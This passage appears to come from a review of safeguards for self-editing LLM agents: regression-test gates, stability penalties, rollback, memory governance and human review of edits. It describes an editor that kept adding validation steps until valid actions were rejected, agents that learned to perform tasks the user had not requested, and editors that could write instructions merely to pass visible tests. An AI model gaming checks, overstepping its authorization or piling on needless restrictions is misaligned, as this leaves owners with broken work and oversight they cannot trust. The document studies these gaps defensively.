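| GPT-5.1 | Complex | 23.9% | 33.4% |
| GPT-5 nano | Simple | 46.8% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5 nano | Complex | 22.8% | 26.7% |

The unrestricted editor kept adding validation steps, each a sensible response to some failure, until the workflow rejected valid actions that were only slightly unusual. The list seems to have helped by keeping the workflow short, which would explain why complex tasks improved too. However, the percentages are consistent with sets of about 14, 30 and 24 simple tasks, so GPT-5.1's gain of 11 points may come from as few as eight tasks.

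Yu and colleagues also tested the method on skill libraries of limited size. The program merged similar skills to make room for new ones and protected useful old skills from deletion. After the agent learned algebra, geometry and number theory in turn, accuracy was higher in all six comparisons, but only by 0.3 to 2.6 points.

An owner can also penalize changes in behavior instead of changes in text. In *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction*, Kolbeinsson, Narsinghani and colleagues (2026) had a model improve prompts for classifying medical records and measured each prompt's *flip rate*, the share of answers that change when a model paraphrases the prompt. A prompt with a low flip rate should give mostly the same answers after rewording, which matters if an editor often rewords passages. However, flip rate does not measure stability over successive edits.

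The experiment ran the loop on three tasks with three models, using 50 labeled examples and three repeats for each pairing. Giving stability the same weight as accuracy lowered the flip rate in eight of the nine pairings, compared with rewarding accuracy alone. Accuracy fell in seven of them. In the most extreme case, Llama-4 Maverick's flip rate dropped from 30.9% to 3.6% while its accuracy dropped from 63.3% to 52.7%. A low flip rate is weak evidence that the answers are right, since a prompt that made the model answer "yes" every time would have a flip rate of zero.

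### Tests that stay with a skill

A penalty on change discourages good and bad edits alike. *Self-Regression-Test* (Yi, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes a validation gate that tries to tell them apart. It stores up to 64 records of past work for each skill, and a model turns these into eight tests. Some check that the final answer is still right, others that the agent still carries out a required step, and others look for mistakes from earlier failures.

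The gate handles a proposed edit as follows:

1. It runs the edited skill on the stored tests, and the edit takes effect if every test passes.
2. If failed tests marked as critical make up more than half of all the tests, the gate keeps the old version.
3. After any other failure, the editor gets up to three attempts at a repair, which must pass the same tests.

The gate worked with four editing methods on three benchmarks, where programs, exact matching or a judge model scored the results. Final accuracy on old tasks averaged 52.4% with the gate and 42.6% without it, while accuracy on new tasks averaged 54.1% with the gate and 55.1% without it. The gain on old tasks was between 8.3 and 11.4 points in all twelve combinations of method and benchmark. Yi and colleagues also tried the penalty on change in one of these combinations.

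| Limit on edits | Points lost on old tasks | Accuracy on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.7 | 62.4% |
| Weaker penalty on change | 11.2 | 56.6% |
| Stronger penalty on change | 7.9 | 49.1% |
| Lasting tests, rejection only | 7.6 | 57.7% |
| Lasting tests with repairs | 7.3 | 60.9% |

The stronger penalty protected performance on old tasks almost as well as the tests did, but it lowered scores on new tasks by 13 points. Repairing rejected edits greatly improved learning, because many contained a useful change along with a harmful one.

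Keeping the tests fixed while the editor repaired its work also reduced harm to old tasks. With fixed tests, 9% of the edits that passed after a repair made old tasks worse, compared with 24% when a model wrote new tests after seeing the edited skill. The rate was higher with new tests because they could be easier than the ones the edit had failed, or the edit could influence their content.

About 88% of proposals eventually passed. Passing shows that an edit preserved the tested behavior, not that it improved anything. Improvement seems much rarer, since only 55 of 388 candidate files set a new best score in the runs by Liu and colleagues.

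### What the tests leave out

Yi and colleagues prove that an accepted edit to one skill can lower the average score on old tasks by at most the share of tasks that the tests do not cover. With 86% coverage, the loss is at most 14 points. The proof assumes that an edit that passes the tests leaves performance unchanged on every covered task, but this assumption did not hold in practice.

| | Covered tasks | Uncovered tasks |
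|---|---|---|
| Share of old tasks | 86% | 14% |
| Chance of a worse result after an accepted edit | 4% | 18% |
| Share of the total loss | 58% | 42% |

A task counted as covered if it resembled one in the tests. Each covered task was much safer than an uncovered one, but there were so many covered tasks that they accounted for most of the loss. An edit can preserve the tested example while breaking a similar one. One edit narrowed a skill to a single customer's ID. It passed a set of eight tests, which included no other customer, but failed a set of twelve.

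Tests drawn from past work can also protect old mistakes. Yi and colleagues recorded faulty results from 60 skills as if they were correct, then proposed the right fix for each. The tests blocked 31% of the fixes. Dropping any test that conflicted with a known correct answer reduced this to 8%, but a deployed agent usually has no such answers to check against. If it learns from ratings, it treats whatever users approved as correct.

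This problem could be serious for the agents that learned to carry out unauthorized tasks. Their approved history contained only tasks that the user had requested, so tests built from it would check that the agent still did those tasks, but no test would include a file containing a task the user had not requested. The bad library would pass, and a later edit that made the agent ask about every task it found in a file might fail. This is an inference, since Yi and colleagues did not run their gate on those agents.

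The gate would have had even less effect on MetaClaw's editor, which only adds skills. A new skill has no history, so Yi and colleagues' method accepts it without tests and writes tests for it later. At each refresh, the method discards any new test that the current version fails. This prevents a faulty test from blocking good edits, but if the skill already contains a bad habit, the rule would also discard a test that exposed it. Yi and colleagues say a refresh cannot turn an unnoticed regression into the new standard, but that holds only if the check that approved the earlier work was right.

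Never updating the tests also has drawbacks. When Yi and colleagues kept the original tests throughout, coverage was 71% and the loss on old tasks was 10.6 points. Refreshing the tests every 50 rounds raised coverage to 86% and cut the loss to 7.3 points, but the final tests no longer covered 22% of the kinds of behavior protected at the start. Carrying the critical tests over at each refresh reduced that share to 9%.

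Other gaps come from how the tests run. Each skill has its own tests, so two edits can each pass but break something when combined. When Yi and colleagues edited pairs of skills that shared a component, both skills kept working in 71.2% of cases, and a joint test raised this to 81.6%. The tests also run in an environment that resets each time, and they missed 47% of faulty edits that caused irreversible actions, such as sending a message before checking it.

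An owner can narrow these gaps by adding test cases that the approved history lacks, such as a file containing a task that the agent should leave alone. But somebody has to think of each case first, and an editor that can read the tests may write instructions that merely pass them. Hiding some of the tests from the editor would make that harder.

### Version history and rollback

Since no gate catches everything, owners also need a way to undo edits. Hermes-Agent keeps earlier text in a ledger, and Yi and colleagues' method stores each version with the tests it passed. Restoring an old version is easy if the owner knows when the problem began. But a rollback can't undo actions the agent has already taken, such as sending an email, and it removes any good edits made after that version.

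*Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, March 2026) proposes a fuller system of safeguards called SSGM. SSGM rejects any new memory that contradicts a protected set of core facts, and filters what the agent reads by source, age and access rights. It also keeps a permanent log of the original observations and periodically corrects the working memory against it. Lam and colleagues present SSGM as a set of design principles and suggest experiments to test it, but they did not build or test it.

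The main theorem is about drift. If each rewrite adds an error of at most ε, the total after 1,000 rewrites could reach 1,000ε. Correcting the memory every 50 rewrites limits the error to about 50ε plus any error that remains after the correction. The theorem assumes that the correction works, but the correction might itself rely on a language model that misreads the log.

The contradiction check would also miss gradual changes. In Lam and colleagues' example, "I like mild spicy food" becomes "likes spicy food" and then "loves very spicy food." Neither rewrite contradicts the version before it, so the check would help only if the original remark were among the core facts. Protecting more facts can block legitimate changes, as Lam and colleagues acknowledge. If a user moves house, the system may reject the new address because it contradicts the old one.

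The log is the most useful part of the proposal. It would record that a user said something once, even after the notes had turned the remark into a rule. When someone corrects a note, as in the experiments by Mao and colleagues, the log would also show what the user originally said.

### Can reviewers catch a bad edit?

At Warp, a person reviews each edit before it takes effect. Yi and colleagues tested this kind of review with 18 graduate students in software engineering, who made 1,080 judgments about whether edits were harmful. When they saw only the changed lines, they were right 54.8% of the time. Half of the edits in the underlying collection were harmful, so guessing would have scored about 50%. When reviewers also had the skill's tests, they were right 84.6% of the time, and their median time per edit fell from 95 to 61 seconds.

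The owner of a personal agent may do worse than these students, who had technical training and knew to look for harmful edits. A list of passed tests could also falsely reassure a reviewer about anything the tests leave out.

Results for real edits were similar. Yi and colleagues examined 204 changes that people had merged into a public collection of agent skills over a year. Of these, 23 later needed a fix because they had broken older behavior. Replaying the changes through the gate gave the following results.

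| Gate's decision | Changes | Later needed a fix |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | 171 | 12 |
| Accept after a repair | 17 | 4 |
| Reject | 16 | 7 |

The gate would therefore have accepted about half of the harmful changes without revision, and more than half of the changes it would have rejected never needed a fix. The number of harmful changes may be higher than recorded, since users can tolerate a problem that nobody fixes.

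The student experiment covered only single edits, so it cannot show how well reviewers notice a change spread over many edits. A series of small edits should be harder to judge, because each may look like harmless tidying to a reviewer who sees only the latest edit.

Automatic gates can also miss gradual decline if they compare each version only with the last. Suppose 20 edits each lower an agent's success rate by one point, starting from 80%. On 200 test tasks, chance alone typically moves the score by about three points, so a gate could easily miss every one of these drops. A comparison with the version before the first edit would show a drop of about 20 points. An owner should therefore keep a trusted version, run it and the current one on the same tasks every few months, and have the reviewer read the two files side by side.
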